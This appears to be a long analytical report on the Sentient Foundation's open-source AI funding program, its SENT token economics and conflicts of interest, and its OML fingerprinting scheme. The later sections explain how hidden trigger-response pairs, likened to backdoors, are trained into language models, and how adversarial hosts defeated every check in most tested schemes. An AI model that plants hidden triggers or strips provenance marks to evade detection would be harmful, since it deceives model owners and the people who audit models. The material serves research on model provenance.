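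Sentient contrasts its investments with grants that take no equity, so it uses "investment" in the strict sense of funding in exchange for equity. Some funders use the word more broadly. DRK Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts nearly 280 "investments" over more than two decades, and many of the recipients are charities with no shares to sell.

Any returns should go back into the program. Similarly, when a program-related investment pays back its original sum, an American foundation generally must add that amount to what it gives away. Sentient made no such commitment in June. It could let the money build up, or spend it on salaries or its own products, without breaking any public promise.

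The foundation could get a substantial amount back from its investments. Suppose it makes ten like the one in Lantern, for a total of $2.5 million. Eight of the startups close with nothing left, one returns the original $250,000, and one produces the $2 million from the table. The foundation gets back $2.25 million, enough for nine more investments of the same size, while ten grants would have returned nothing. But the money might take a decade to come back, and without the one big success the foundation would have lost 90% of its $2.5 million. Investing stretches a charitable budget only if the foundation picks at least a few startups that succeed. Most of the return comes from companies that somebody wants to buy, and the buyer may well be one of the large closed companies that the program exists to oppose.

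### A funder with its own network

At its launch, the Sentient Foundation described itself as operating with "neutrality and transparency". It will find neutrality difficult because it gives grants, will hold stakes in startups and promotes GRID, Sentient Labs' network of agents and models.

Grants and stakes can conflict without GRID. Suppose the foundation holds its SAFE in Lantern, and an independent developer asks for a grant to build a free version of the feature that Lantern charges for. The free version might do very well on the program's published criteria but also make the foundation's stake worthless, so the foundation could be tempted to reject the application. It could also be tempted to fund a software library mainly because Lantern depends on it. These temptations are weaker than at a venture capital firm, whose managers usually take a share of the profits, but they remain because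 a foundation with good returns can hire more people and run more programs.

GRID creates a larger conflict of interest. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the network launched with more than 40 agents, 50 data sources and over 10 models, and that it lets builders earn money from their agents. GRID needs a steady supply of good new agents, data sources and models, and the people who make them are the people who apply to the program. Hack VC's *Why We Were Early Investors in Sentient* credits the foundation with already having supported the creation of ROMA, which feeds into GRID. If the SENT token gains value as GRID grows, anyone at the foundation who holds it also has a personal interest in that growth.

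The foundation also competes with some of its likely applicants. In November, it hired Julie Belião, formerly of Mozilla.ai, to lead product development and help turn its research into tools for developers and businesses. A team with a better framework than ROMA would have to describe its plans to a rival when applying for money. Fundraising adds another pressure, because major institutions and funds may prefer projects that look good in a presentation over dull but essential maintenance. The foundation has advertised for a Director of Strategic Partnerships for Capital Markets, whose duties included raising money from such institutions.

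Other crypto organisations are more open about using investment to build up their own networks. The Sei Foundation, which supports the Sei blockchain, has an investment arm with a $65 million science fund. Sei Development Foundation's *Biopharma Veteran and Venture Capital Leader Michael Baran Joins Sapien Capital* says the fund's investments are meant to establish Sei as the "infrastructure rails and backbone" of health and biotechnology. Sentient has not said that recipients must join GRID, or that joining would help them.

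There is a good case for some overlap. GRID could bring a small developer paying customers, which a grant can't do, and people who build agents are well placed to judge other people's agents. The grant terms also protect recipients. If the foundation really places no limits on a project's future, a grantee can take the money and join a competing network, though it might then have difficulty getting a second grant.

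The foundation could fix most of this fairly easily. It could state in writing that joining GRID has no effect on an application, publish a list of its stakes, and keep the people who manage those stakes out of decisions on competing projects. Outsiders could then at least check whether GRID's contributors were winning a suspicious share of the money.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The foundation's four selection criteria are technical capability, effect on the wider ecosystem, openness and long-term potential, and none mentions safety. The foundation has not published weights for the criteria or said whether it will apply them in the same way to grants and investments.

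The weight given to each criterion could easily decide who wins. A maintainer who has kept a widely used library working for ten years would score very well on ecosystem and openness, since thousands of projects depend on the library and all its code is public. But the library contains nothing technically new, and the most it can do in future is keep working. A startup with an impressive closed model and one open tool has nearly the opposite profile. If long-term potential means potential to grow, the startup could beat the maintainer even for a grant. The foundation would do better to judge grants mainly on public benefit and use growth as a test only for investments.

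"Ecosystem" is also ambiguous. It could mean everyone who uses open-source AI or only the developers and companies around Sentient. The foundation used the word both ways in June, when it complained that the open-source ecosystem lacked funding and thanked a growing "ecosystem network" of its own supporters. An applicant with no connection to GRID has a much better chance under the broad reading.

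The planned advisory council could settle such questions. It is supposed to help set priorities and make sure the program meets the open-source community's needs, and The Next Web adds that it will guide future decisions. Members with long experience of open-source AI would know which unglamorous projects everybody relies on. They would also know many of the applicants, and some might want to apply themselves, so the council would need rules about when a member must step aside.

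The council's usefulness as a check on the foundation depends on what it sees. If it only met twice a year to discuss priorities, it could recommend more money for maintenance, but it would never learn that the foundation had turned down a competitor of GRID. It might catch such a conflict of interest if it reviewed a list of proposed awards that marked the foundation's interests.

### Awards since the launch

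Web searches on 6 December 2026 for the program, the foundation and Sachi Kamiya, its director of venture and growth, found no grant or investment recipients, award amounts, council members or new partners. The foundation may have made awards privately, and some recipients may prefer to announce their awards themselves. It has publicized other work. In October it launched a public test of methods for tracing where models came from (Sentient, 2026), and Belião's appointment followed three weeks later.

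It is not unusual for a funder to go five and a half months without naming a recipient. NLnet (2026), a Dutch foundation that supports open-source projects, announced 47 grants on 15 October from a round that had closed in April. The OpenAI Foundation was faster. It reopened applications to its community fund on 15 June, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and named the recipients on 1 October. Both funders had to compare a whole round of applications before announcing anything. Sentient reviews applications as they arrive, so it could have announced its first award as soon as it made one.

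NLnet is also a good model for what to publish. Its announcement links to a separate page for each project, including an open design for a wind turbine and a tool that simulates the physics of circuit boards, so anyone can examine the projects and dispute NLnet's choices. Sentient could publish similar pages that also identify each project's open component and disclose whether the project has any connection with GRID.

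The lack of new partners is slightly more significant than the lack of recipients, because the foundation gave no date for its first awards but said in June that it expected to announce more partners in the coming months.

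## The foundation, its sister company and its crypto token

Sentient began as a startup in January 2024, two years before the nonprofit that now runs the $42 million program was announced. The nonprofit and the company have the same founders, and both depend on the crypto token SENT.

### Founders, investors and legal entities

Two of Sentient's three individual founders are professors: Pramod Viswanath of Princeton, who teaches engineering, and Himanshu Tyagi of the Indian Institute of Science, who teaches electrical communication engineering. The third, Sandeep Nailwal, co-founded Polygon, a blockchain project (a blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement). According to Inc42, an Indian business news site, the launch team also included Sensys, a firm that develops open-source AI ventures. Nailwal told Inc42 that he supported Sentient mainly because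 it was building on Polygon's technology.

In July 2024 Sentient announced an $85 million seed round, a startup's first large sale to investors. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund led it with Pantera Capital and Framework Ventures, two firms known mainly for investing in crypto. Sentient had about 20 staff at the time. Tyagi said the money would go towards engineers, the platform and a community of developers. The Block's *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund co-leads $85 million seed round* adds that Sentient raised the money between March and May, and that Nailwal declined to discuss the deal's structure or valuation. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the investors bought shares, rights to a future crypto token, or both. When asked about a token in July, Tyagi said "Eventually, something like that will be done".

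The foundation's history is confusing because its name was in use before its public launch. Inc42 used the name "Sentient Foundation" in July 2024. In August 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Sentient launches The GRID to connect and make money from open AI* (2025) used it for a startup backed by venture capital. *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a fact sheet dated 20 January 2026 from the South Korean crypto exchange Coinone, lists three legal entities: Sentient Labs in the United States, and Sentient Labs Pte. Ltd. and Sentient Foundation in Singapore. It lists the foundation as the issuer of SENT.

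The foundation announced its launch as a nonprofit a month later, on 19 February, although the legal entity already existed. Older statements about "the foundation" may describe the startup instead. It is also unclear which of the three entities holds whatever remains of the $85 million.

Sentient Labs does the research and builds the products, including ROMA and a family of models called Dobby. The Sentient Foundation awards grants, promotes safety standards, recruits academics and governments as advisers, and campaigns for open AGI. It also says it makes sure that the company's work serves the wider goal of open and aligned AGI. The two organizations' work overlaps, since the foundation now has its own head of product and, according to Hack VC, supported ROMA's creation.

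### SENT and who gets it

SENT is a crypto token that Sentient created on the Ethereum blockchain in May 2025. It was trading on exchanges by 23 January 2026, according to headlines collected by Invezz. The total supply is 34,359,738,368 SENT (2^35).

A week before trading began, Sentient published its plan for dividing the token supply. ChandlerZ's *Sentient announces token economics, how will the market price it?* (2026) reported each group's share. Coinone's longer document, *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), also gives the vesting schedule, which determines when each group receives its tokens.

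| Group | Share | SENT | Released at launch | Release of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community programs and airdrops (free handouts to users) | 44% | 15.12 billion | 30% | Evenly over four years |
| Ecosystem and research | 19.55% | 6.72 billion | 30% | Evenly over four years |
| Team | 22% | 7.56 billion | None | Nothing for a year; six years in all |
| Investors | 12.45% | 4.28 billion | None | Nothing for a year, then evenly over four years |
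| Public sale | 2% | 687 million | All | |

Coinone's two documents differ slightly on when the schedule ends. The longer one includes the team's locked first year in the six years, while the fact sheet shows tokens being released for seven years. Either way, the team and investors can't sell any of these tokens until January 2027.

Sentient adds up the community, ecosystem and public-sale shares and calls the total, 65.55%, the community's allocation. That label is generous, because almost a third of the total is the ecosystem pool, which pays for research, infrastructure and the foundation's own running costs. Users may benefit from this spending, but they don't receive the tokens.

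The launch releases come to 21.07% of the supply, or 7.24 billion SENT. FXEmpire's *Sentient (SENT) Profile & Statistics* still gave that number as the circulating supply on 22 June, five months after launch, when the schedule should have added about 1.6 billion more. Sentient may have held those tokens back, or the site may not have updated its count. CoinDesk's undated *Sentient* page lists 9.10 billion in circulation, roughly what the schedule would produce after six months.

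The count affects the token's market value, which is its price multiplied by the number in circulation. FXEmpire put that value at $104 million on 22 June, at a price of 1.437 cents. Including the scheduled releases would have raised it to about $127 million. *Sentient Reaches Self Reported Market Capitalization of $99.25 Million (SENT)* (Lincoln, 2026) put the value slightly lower in September, using a figure that Sentient itself reports.

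### How GRID is meant to pay people

SENT's main purpose is to pay the people who add to GRID. Sentient's plan works as a loop:

1. A developer connects a project, such as an agent or a dataset, to GRID.
2. People use it, usually through an app called Sentient Chat, and pay in SENT. One project can also pay another, as when an agent buys data.
3. Holders of SENT stake tokens on projects they believe in, which means committing the tokens to the network for a time.
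4. GRID divides a yearly pot of rewards among the projects. A project gets more if holders have staked more on it, if people use it more and if it earns more. Votes by leading AI experts, whom Sentient calls "reps", also influence the division.
5. The project's builders and the holders who staked on it share the reward. A project that pays its backers well attracts more stakes, and the loop starts again.

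The yearly pot is 2% of the total supply. In dollars, at the price on 22 June, the day before the foundation announced its program, that is:

*2% × 34,359,738,368 ≈ 687 million SENT*

*687 million × $0.01437 ≈ $9.9 million*

The same tokens would have been worth $33 million at the record price of 4.805 cents, which CoinGecko's *Sentient* dates to 31 January. Sentient takes the tokens for the pot from the 44% community pool rather than creating new ones, and locks whatever is left at the end of the year. Still, each reward puts tokens on the market that nobody could sell before.

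If Lantern, the invented startup with a framework for research agents, joined GRID and earned 1% of a year's rewards, it would receive 6.9 million SENT, worth about $99,000 in June. It would have to share that with its backers. This might pay one engineer for part of a year. If the price halved before Lantern sold the tokens, its income would halve too, even if its framework were just as popular.

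The loop rewards holders who spot good projects early, so many people have a reason to look for neglected work, and no committee has to approve it. But holders profit by staking on whatever will earn the largest rewards, which isn't always the most useful project. A builder with a lot of SENT could also stake on its own work. Counting usage and revenue should help, but a builder can fake both by paying its own agent. Most of the payment comes back to the builder, and the extra rewards could exceed any fee GRID keeps. The expert votes offer some protection against this if the experts look closely.

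It isn't clear how much of the loop was running when the foundation announced its program. SiliconANGLE described staking rewards as a feature of GRID in August 2025, five months before SENT began trading. In January 2026 Coinone wrote that paid access to Sentient Chat was coming soon. An anonymous rating site, Own Your Mind, reported in the spring that GRID's main network was not yet live. *Sentient Staking*, a page on the staking tracker Staking Rewards, shows neither a reward rate nor an amount staked, though the site may lack the data. None of this is strong evidence, but it suggests that GRID was not yet a dependable source of income for developers.

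Even if the loop worked, it would pay for things people already use, so a researcher with a promising idea and no product would earn almost nothing from it. Grants can fund that kind of research, so the $42 million program makes sense alongside GRID and not only as a substitute for it.

### Where the $42 million could come from

The foundation has not disclosed where the money comes from. There are several possible sources, and the foundation could be combining them.

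One possible source is the original $85 million in venture money, but the program would take almost half of it, and by June 2026 Sentient had already been paying staff for two years. The investors had backed a plan to build a platform. They might accept a large grant program if they thought it would bring developers to GRID, but it would be an unusual use of a startup's capital.

In January 2026, Sentient announced Franklin Templeton as a strategic investor, according to an Invezz headline. I expect the deal brought in some cash, but its size is not public.

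The public sale of SENT also raised money, but almost certainly less than the program's $42 million. To raise that much, its 687 million tokens would have had to sell for 6.1 cents each, well above SENT's highest price to date. Sentient had also promised buyers a lower price than its investors paid.

The program's partners may be contributing. Alibaba Cloud could offer computing time, which a funder might count at list price even though it costs a cloud company less to provide. Franklin Templeton could add cash. CryptoRank suggests that a financial firm would want open AI to succeed because the firm could inspect how a system reaches its decisions and would depend less on a single supplier. But Franklin Templeton invests in Sentient as well as supporting the program, so its involvement, like that of the founders' two universities, is not an independent endorsement.

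The remaining possibility is the tokens. Sentient set aside the community pool partly for "community grants", which would fit the grant track. The ecosystem pool's purpose is the closest match, since it is meant to develop the ecosystem and fund research. It could plausibly cover startup investments too.

### What the ecosystem pool could supply

Whether the ecosystem pool could pay for the program is a matter of arithmetic, although a pool that could pay is not evidence that it did. The pool holds 19.55% of the supply, or 6.717 billion SENT. At the price on 22 June:

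*Released at launch: 30% × 6.717 billion ≈ 2.015 billion SENT ≈ $29.0 million*

*Released each year for four years: 70% × 6.717 billion ÷ 4 ≈ 1.176 billion SENT ≈ $16.9 million*

By the day of the announcement, five months of releases would have added about $7 million to the launch amount, for a total of $36 million. Even if Sentient had spent none of it, the pool wouldn't have released enough to cover the whole $42 million until about the end of October.

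But the pool also funds the foundation's running costs, research and infrastructure. If these took, hypothetically, $8 million a year, the pool would have released enough for the program by the middle of 2027. That would be soon enough, because the foundation has set no end date.

The result depends heavily on the price:

| Price of SENT | Released at launch | Released each year | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
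| 1.180 cents (record low, 6 June 2026) | $23.8 million | $13.9 million | $79.3 million |
| 1.437 cents (22 June 2026) | $29.0 million | $16.9 million | $96.5 million |
| 2.134 cents (CoinDesk, undated) | $43.0 million | $25.1 million | $143.3 million |
| 4.805 cents (record high, 31 January 2026) | $96.8 million | $56.5 million | $322.8 million |

All these figures assume that the foundation could sell every token at the quoted price, which it couldn't. Buyers on an exchange offer different prices, and a seller uses up the best offers first and then has to accept lower ones. According to CoinGecko's July figures for ten of the markets that trade SENT, sales of about $1.6 million in total would push the price down by 2%. The program is 27 times that size. A quick sale would exhaust the good offers long before it raised $42 million and would lower the value of the tokens still in the pool.

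A slow sale would do much less damage, because new buyers arrive every day. The market could probably absorb $42 million of SENT sold evenly over two years, which comes to about $57,500 a day, or 0.6% of the $9.7 million traded daily in July.

Traders may react before any sale, though. CoinMarketCap's *Latest Sentient (SENT) News Update*, a machine-written summary, describes "a major treasury move" that made the market cautious. The foundation would also have competition from January 2027, when the team and investors start to receive tokens they can sell. If it sold at an average of 20% below the June price, it would need 3.65 billion SENT, more than half the pool, to raise $42 million. Paying recipients in SENT wouldn't avoid the problem, since maintainers who need money for rent would have to sell the tokens themselves.

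### Whether the foundation is independent

In its launch release, the foundation promised to be a neutral steward of open AGI but did not mention SENT, name a board or explain who funds it.

Staff who hold SENT have a personal interest in GRID's growth. The token plan sets aside 22% of SENT for employees, founders and major contractors of both the foundation and Sentient Labs. That share was worth about $109 million at the June price, more than twice the size of the program. Individual awards are not public, and some of the foundation's staff may have none, but a holding of 10 million SENT, for example, would have been worth about $144,000 in June.

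The foundation's budget creates a similar problem even for staff who own no tokens. The foundation pays its running costs from the ecosystem pool, whose value fell by about 70% between the January peak and late June, so anyone who wants to keep their job there has a reason to care about the token's price.

The foundation does not appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest thing to a reply is Sentient's explanation of the team's vesting schedule, as summarised by Coinone. Sentient says the schedule is among the longest in the industry and is meant to keep staff focused on the network's lasting health and aligned with the community. A long schedule is a good answer to the worry that insiders will talk up the price and sell, but it doesn't resolve the worry about neutrality, because it ties staff to SENT for longer. A neutral steward would sometimes have to put the health of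 open-source AI ahead of the health of Sentient's network.

Sentient's defenders could fairly reply that every funder depends on some source of money, and that a foundation funded by donations from a large technology company would have to worry about pleasing it. A token at least has many owners. The foundation compares its mission to Linux and Android. Rival companies pay for much of Linux's development, and nobody sells a token whose price depends on its use. Android's code is open too, but Google directs the project and profits from it. Sentient is currently closer to Android, because it has one company, one token and one set of founders behind it.

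The foundation could reduce its financial ties to SENT by paying its own staff only in cash and by converting enough SENT into dollars to cover a few years of its budget. It could also, at no cost, publish how much SENT its decision-makers hold.

### Whether SENT holders vote on the program

In principle, SENT holders have a say in how Sentient spends its money. Those who stake their tokens can vote on yearly rewards, network upgrades and treasury spending through the Sentient DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which members govern by voting with tokens).

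There is no sign that token holders vote on the $42 million. The announcement mentions only the planned advisory council. Own Your Mind reported in the spring that voting had not started and that the founders and the foundation made all the decisions. CoinMarketCap's *What is Sentient (SENT)?* (2026), a machine-written page from 24 November, still lists voting among the token's uses but cites no vote. Holders could reasonably ask why nobody consulted them if the program's money comes from the treasury, but they have no obvious claim if it comes from investors or partners.

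A vote might not make the program much more independent. The team and investors will eventually own 34.45% of all SENT. It is unclear from Sentient's published summary whether they can vote with locked tokens. If they can, they would have had 62% of the votes at launch, out of a total made up of their tokens and all those then in circulation. Ordinary holders also have a stake in the price. A grant to someone who maintains a free library outside GRID would do little for them, and they might well vote it down.

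## How the maker of a freely downloadable model could be paid

A grant can pay for one model, but its maker will soon need money for the next. Selling access is hard once the weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying. Economists call this the free-rider problem. When people can use something without helping to pay for it, too few people are willing to produce it.

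Suppose a company spends $10 million training a model and then publishes the weights. Any host can run the model at a cost of $1 per million tokens. The company would like to charge $1.50 and put the extra 50 cents towards its training costs, but a rival host has no training costs to recover, so it can charge $1.10. If the company matches that price, it has to process 100 trillion tokens to get its $10 million back, five times as many as at $1.50.

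### How open developers earn money now

The most obvious source of income is hosting. Some customers will pay a little more to rent a model from its maker, who knows it best. But other companies can offer the same model, and an open licence doesn't usually require them to share their income with the maker. Fireworks AI, for example, hosts Sentient's Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B.

Developers can also sell support. Red Hat charges businesses for a tested and supported version of vLLM, a free program for running models. This works best for complicated software that customers depend on, so the maker of a model that runs well without help earns little this way.

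A third option is to publish the weights of weaker models and sell access to stronger ones, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. The free models attract developers, but the company has a reason never to publish its best models.

Some makers don't need the model to earn anything because a sponsor pays. DeepSeek relies on money from its parent company's hedge fund. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement fragile and impractical for most others. Grants such as NLnet's are similar, though usually much smaller. Sentient also plans to reward builders in SENT.

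None of these charges people for using the downloaded model itself, though a maker can try to do so through its licence. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. But Cheng and colleagues point out that Meta can enforce this only if it can recognise a Llama model inside another company's product, perhaps after the company has altered it.

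### What OML promises

Sentient's answer is OML, which Cheng and colleagues spell out as "open-access, monetizable, loyal". They define the three terms as follows:

- An open-access model is one that people can download and run on their own machines. They compare it to a finished program that a company distributes without the source code.
- A monetizable model lets its owner authorise and charge for every use, even if the owner catches unpaid use only afterwards.
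- A loyal model works properly only when the owner has given permission for that particular use in advance.

In the ideal version, a user who wants to ask question *x* first sends the owner a short digest of it, *h(x)*. The owner combines the digest with a secret key, *k*, to produce a permission:

*p = σ(h(x), k)*

Here *σ* is a signing procedure that nobody can imitate without the key. The user gives the model both *x* and *p*. The answer is nearly as good as the original model's if the permission is valid, and useless if it is missing, forged or copied from another question.

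The difficulty is that the user has the files and can search them for the permission check. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways of protecting it:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Can users inspect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Tangles the check into the model's code | A determined expert can untangle it | No |
| Secure hardware | Unlocks the model only inside a sealed part of a chip | Users need suitable chips and must trust the chip's maker | No |
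| Encryption | Runs the model on encrypted data, and the owner decrypts the result | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | No |
| Fingerprinting (OML 1.0) | Detects unpaid use afterwards | A cheat can use the model until caught | Yes |

Even a perfect lock would have a limit, because a customer who buys enough answers can use them to train a copy. Cheng and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, an owner who wants to prevent this must sell fewer than about

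*N = c × (d + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²*

answers, where *d* measures how complicated the model is, *ε* is the copy's average error, *δ* is the chance that the copy turns out worse than that, and *c* is a constant. A copier who wants half the error needs about four times as many answers. For a large model *d* may be so big that the limit hardly matters, and closed models have the same weakness. Still, it is awkward for a payment system that the most popular models, which sell the most answers, are the easiest to copy.

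### How OML 1.0 catches unpaid use

Sentient chose fingerprinting for its first version, OML 1.0. It doesn't lock the model at all, and relies on hosts being afraid of losing money. The model's owner works with hosts, who run the model for the public, and provers, who check on the hosts. A platform keeps the records:

1. A host signs a licence, puts up collateral and receives a copy of the model with secret fingerprints in it.
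2. Whenever a user asks a question, the host requests permission from the platform, which records the use so that the owner can charge for it.
3. The host runs the model and returns the answer.
4. From time to time a prover, posing as an ordinary user, asks one of the secret questions and sends the answer to the platform.
5. If the answer matches the fingerprint and the platform has no record of giving permission, the host loses collateral.

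If a host skips the permission step for a fraction *α* of its questions, and provers ask *n* secret questions, its chance of escaping is:

*(1 − α)ⁿ*

A host that hides 5% of its traffic has about a 0.6% chance of going undetected in 100 tests. One that hides only 1% has a 37% chance, but this falls to about one in 30,000 after 1,024 tests. These figures assume that every fingerprint works and that the host can't tell a test from an ordinary question.

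The collateral can be fairly small if cheating is likely to be caught. Suppose the host that hides 5% of its traffic would save $20,000 in fees. After 100 tests it is almost certain to be caught, so collateral slightly above $20,000 is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If its chance of being caught were only 1%, the collateral would have to be over $2 million.

Collateral deters only people who have deposited it. If a host leaks its copy, a stranger who runs that copy has signed no agreement and has no deposit to lose. The fingerprints might show whose copy leaked, but the owner would have to pursue the stranger in court.

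The scheme has drawbacks for honest users too. In the detailed version of OML 1.0, the host sends each question to the platform before answering it, so a hospital hosting the model could no longer keep its patients' records to itself. Cheng and colleagues therefore rate fingerprinted models as private only when the owner isn't charging for use. A deposit would also be a nuisance for a hobbyist or a small charity.

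### Fingerprints as evidence

A fingerprint is a secret question and answer that the owner trains into the model. The technique comes from computer security, where attackers use similar hidden triggers, called backdoors, to make a model misbehave. Cheng and colleagues set four criteria for a good scheme. The model must stay as useful as before. The owner must be able to prove that an answer came from the model, without being able to make false claims about other models. The model must be able to hold many fingerprints, and a dishonest host must not be able to remove them without damaging it.

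Choosing the answer involves a trade-off between the first two criteria. Suppose the secret question is "What is a good name for a grey cat?" Most models would say "Smokey" or "Ash". If the owner trains the model to answer "carburettor", no other model is likely to match it, but learning thousands of such absurd pairs damages the model's other knowledge. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, propose choosing answers just outside the most likely group, which they call perinucleus sampling. "Pewter" might be such an answer, because it is plausible enough to do little damage but another model would rarely choose it.

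One match proves little, but several can prove a great deal. If an unrelated model gives the secret answer once in 1,000 tries, the chance that it matches five independent fingerprints is:

*(1/1,000)⁵ = 1/10¹⁵*

That is one in a million billion, provided the owner asks exactly five questions. If the owner asks 1,000 questions and counts any five matches as proof, an unrelated model will pass about once in 270 attempts. The matches also may not be independent, because models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers. A fair test would fix the number of questions and the pass mark in advance, and try the same questions on unrelated models.

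The people running the test could also cheat. A prover who knew the secret answers could frame an honest host by inventing a conversation, so Cheng and colleagues would give provers only the questions. The platform knows both the questions and the answers, so it could falsely claim that an ordinary answer was a fingerprint. To prevent this, the researchers suggest tying the fingerprints to a cryptographic record that nobody can change after release. Sentient would need something like this because its platform would both keep the accounts and decide who had broken the rules.

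### How many fingerprints a model can carry

OML 1.0 needs a large supply of fingerprints because each one works only once. After a test, the host has seen the question and can block it. A supply of 1,024 lasts almost three years at one test a day, but only 43 days at one an hour.

Cheng and colleagues tested how many fingerprints they could add to Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, and measured its performance on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fingerprints that used random strings of characters did little harm to performance, but a host could easily spot them. Natural-sounding questions were harder to spot but lowered performance considerably. When the researchers repeatedly averaged the new weights with the original ones during training, performance stayed near its original level with up to 1,024 fingerprints. Adding that many took about an hour on four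 modest graphics chips.

The fingerprints also have to survive ordinary use. Many hosts attach standing instructions to every question, such as "answer cheerfully". With ten instructions of this kind, only 61.9% of the fingerprints in the basic Mistral model still worked. Training the fingerprints with sample instructions raised this to 98.7%, but the model's benchmark score fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Gentler training kept 94.2% working with a score of 0.50. In the version of Mistral that follows instructions, training raised the share of working fingerprints from 47.1% to 98.1% with no loss in its score of 0.60. This result is more encouraging because hosts usually serve models of this kind to the public.

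A host may also fine-tune the model for its own business. The researchers imitated this with 50,000 examples of instructions and answers:

| Fingerprints added | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Performance stayed within 5% of the original model's even with 8,192 fingerprints. But increasing the number added from 1,024 to 8,192 left only 64% more that worked, so the method was approaching its limit. Oh and colleagues report much better results with perinucleus sampling. They could add tens of thousands of fingerprints, and about 4,000 survived fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 when they paired ordinary English phrases at random. At one test an hour, 4,000 fingerprints would last five and a half months.

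### What happens when a host tries to evade detection

All these experiments involve hosts that alter the model for innocent reasons. A host that wants to avoid fees will look for ways around the fingerprints. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, September 2025) tested ten recent schemes against such a host, including Sentient's perinucleus method. Four of the five authors had worked on OML, so they deserve some credit for publishing a result damaging to it.

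They assumed that the host had the weights and knew how the scheme worked in general, but didn't know the secret questions and answers and had no other model of equal quality to use. In eight of the ten schemes, including Sentient's, every fingerprint check failed. In the other two, 94% and 65% failed. Evading the checks left the models highly useful to ordinary customers.

This undermines the main defence in the original OML paper, which was to add more fingerprints. Extra fingerprints help when each has an independent chance of surviving. If they all share a weakness, 10,000 fail as easily as ten. In the formula, the chance of escaping detection depends on the share of questions that are both unpaid and detectable. If that share is zero, the host always escapes, no matter how many tests the provers run or how large the deposit is.

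Fingerprints are still useful against people who don't expect a check. In 2024 a team released a model, Llama3-V, without saying that they had built it from someone else's. Nasery and colleagues note that outsiders exposed it using a form of fingerprinting. Embarrassment was enough to make the team withdraw the model, without anyone having to seize collateral. But a payment system has to work against hosts with money at stake, who have the most reason to learn how to evade it. Sentient could add ordinary contract terms, such as a right to inspect a host's servers, though this would make OML more like conventional software licensing.

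Researchers have since proposed other kinds of fingerprint. One hides a statistical pattern in the model's answers on certain subjects, so that no single answer gives it away. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that this method survived every test on three small models, including attempts to disguise the model's answers, while two older schemes often failed. The scheme that held up best in the study by Nasery and colleagues also used statistical patterns, but a host could still defeat most of its checks. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's identity across many answers and recovers it from the overall pattern. It reports complete success on three open-weight models after every change tested. That is promising, but Sentient's earlier fingerprints also looked strong until somebody designed attacks against them.

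*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require planting anything in the model. The test collects answers from a suspect model, measures how likely the owner's model would have been to produce each successive word, and compares the result with the same measurement for unrelated models. When set to wrongly flag 3% of unrelated models, it caught between 54% and 100% of the altered copies, depending on which of six models they were made from.

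A 3% error rate is fine for deciding whom to investigate but much too high for taking somebody's deposit. If the platform checks 1,000 hosts and 20 of them are secretly using the model, a test that catches 90% of cheats will find 18 of them but also flag about 29 innocent hosts. Sentient apparently doesn't consider the problem solved, since it opened a public test of tracing methods in October 2026.

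### Loyal models and Dobby

Payment is only part of what Sentient wants from OML. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that OML 1.0 provides openness and monetization "but not Loyalty", because nothing stops a host from using the model in ways the owner forbids. Oh and colleagues took up loyalty in their 2025 paper and gave it a broader meaning:

*Loyalty = community ownership + alignment + control*

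Ownership means that people use the model only with the community's approval and that the community's members share the income. Alignment means that the model reflects the community's values. Control means that the model performs certain functions in a fixed, predictable way that the community has chosen.

The same system of deposits is also meant to protect the model's values. In one example, a community builds a model committed to free speech, and a host retrains it to refuse political questions. Provers would show that the host's chatbot uses the community's model and that its values have changed, and the host would lose its deposit. This has the same weakness as the payment scheme, since the provers first have to recognise the model. They also have to agree on when its values have changed, which is much harder to settle than whether an answer matches a secret word.

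Sentient first tried to make a loyal model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama into a family of models called Dobby. Sentient's *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B* describes two small versions, which the company released partly to gather feedback for one with 70 billion weights. The training data included texts about crypto and libertarian thought, general instructions, safety examples and parts of Sentient's paper on OML. According to Sentient's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, the models hold to personal freedom, decentralization and crypto "even when coerced to speak otherwise".

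Sentient (2025) announced in February that 650,000 people had taken part in a campaign offering partial ownership of Dobby. Each had to pass a randomized IQ test to get an NFT, a unique digital certificate on a blockchain, which they could later use to claim a share of the model and some of its fingerprints. There can't have been enough fingerprints for everyone to have their own. Even if Dobby carried 50,000, thirteen people would have to share each one and keep it secret until a prover used it.

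Dobby has not shown that OML can pay a model's maker. Oh and colleagues describe Dobby's fingerprints as a way to identify models derived from it, and leave charging for use as a later milestone. *How to use Sentient's Dobby-70B* (2025) tells readers to download the model from the website Hugging Face and doesn't require a deposit. Meta's licence also limits the community's ownership. Sentient's *Dobby-Mini-Unhinged-Plus-Llama-3.1-8B* requires users to accept that licence, so Dobby's owners can't grant any right that Meta has withheld. The page for that version showed only 19 downloads in the previous month, though this doesn't count people who used Dobby through a hosting company.

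### To whom a model should be loyal

Sentient has given several answers to the question of whom a model should be loyal to. *OML and the Sentient Protocol*, a post on its forum, describes a loyal model as one locked against uses that conflict with its owner's values. Oh and colleagues want the model to be loyal to the community that builds it. Sentient's Hugging Face page says AGI should be loyal "not to corporations, but to humanity". The owner, the community and humanity often want different things, and none of the answers mentions the person using the model.

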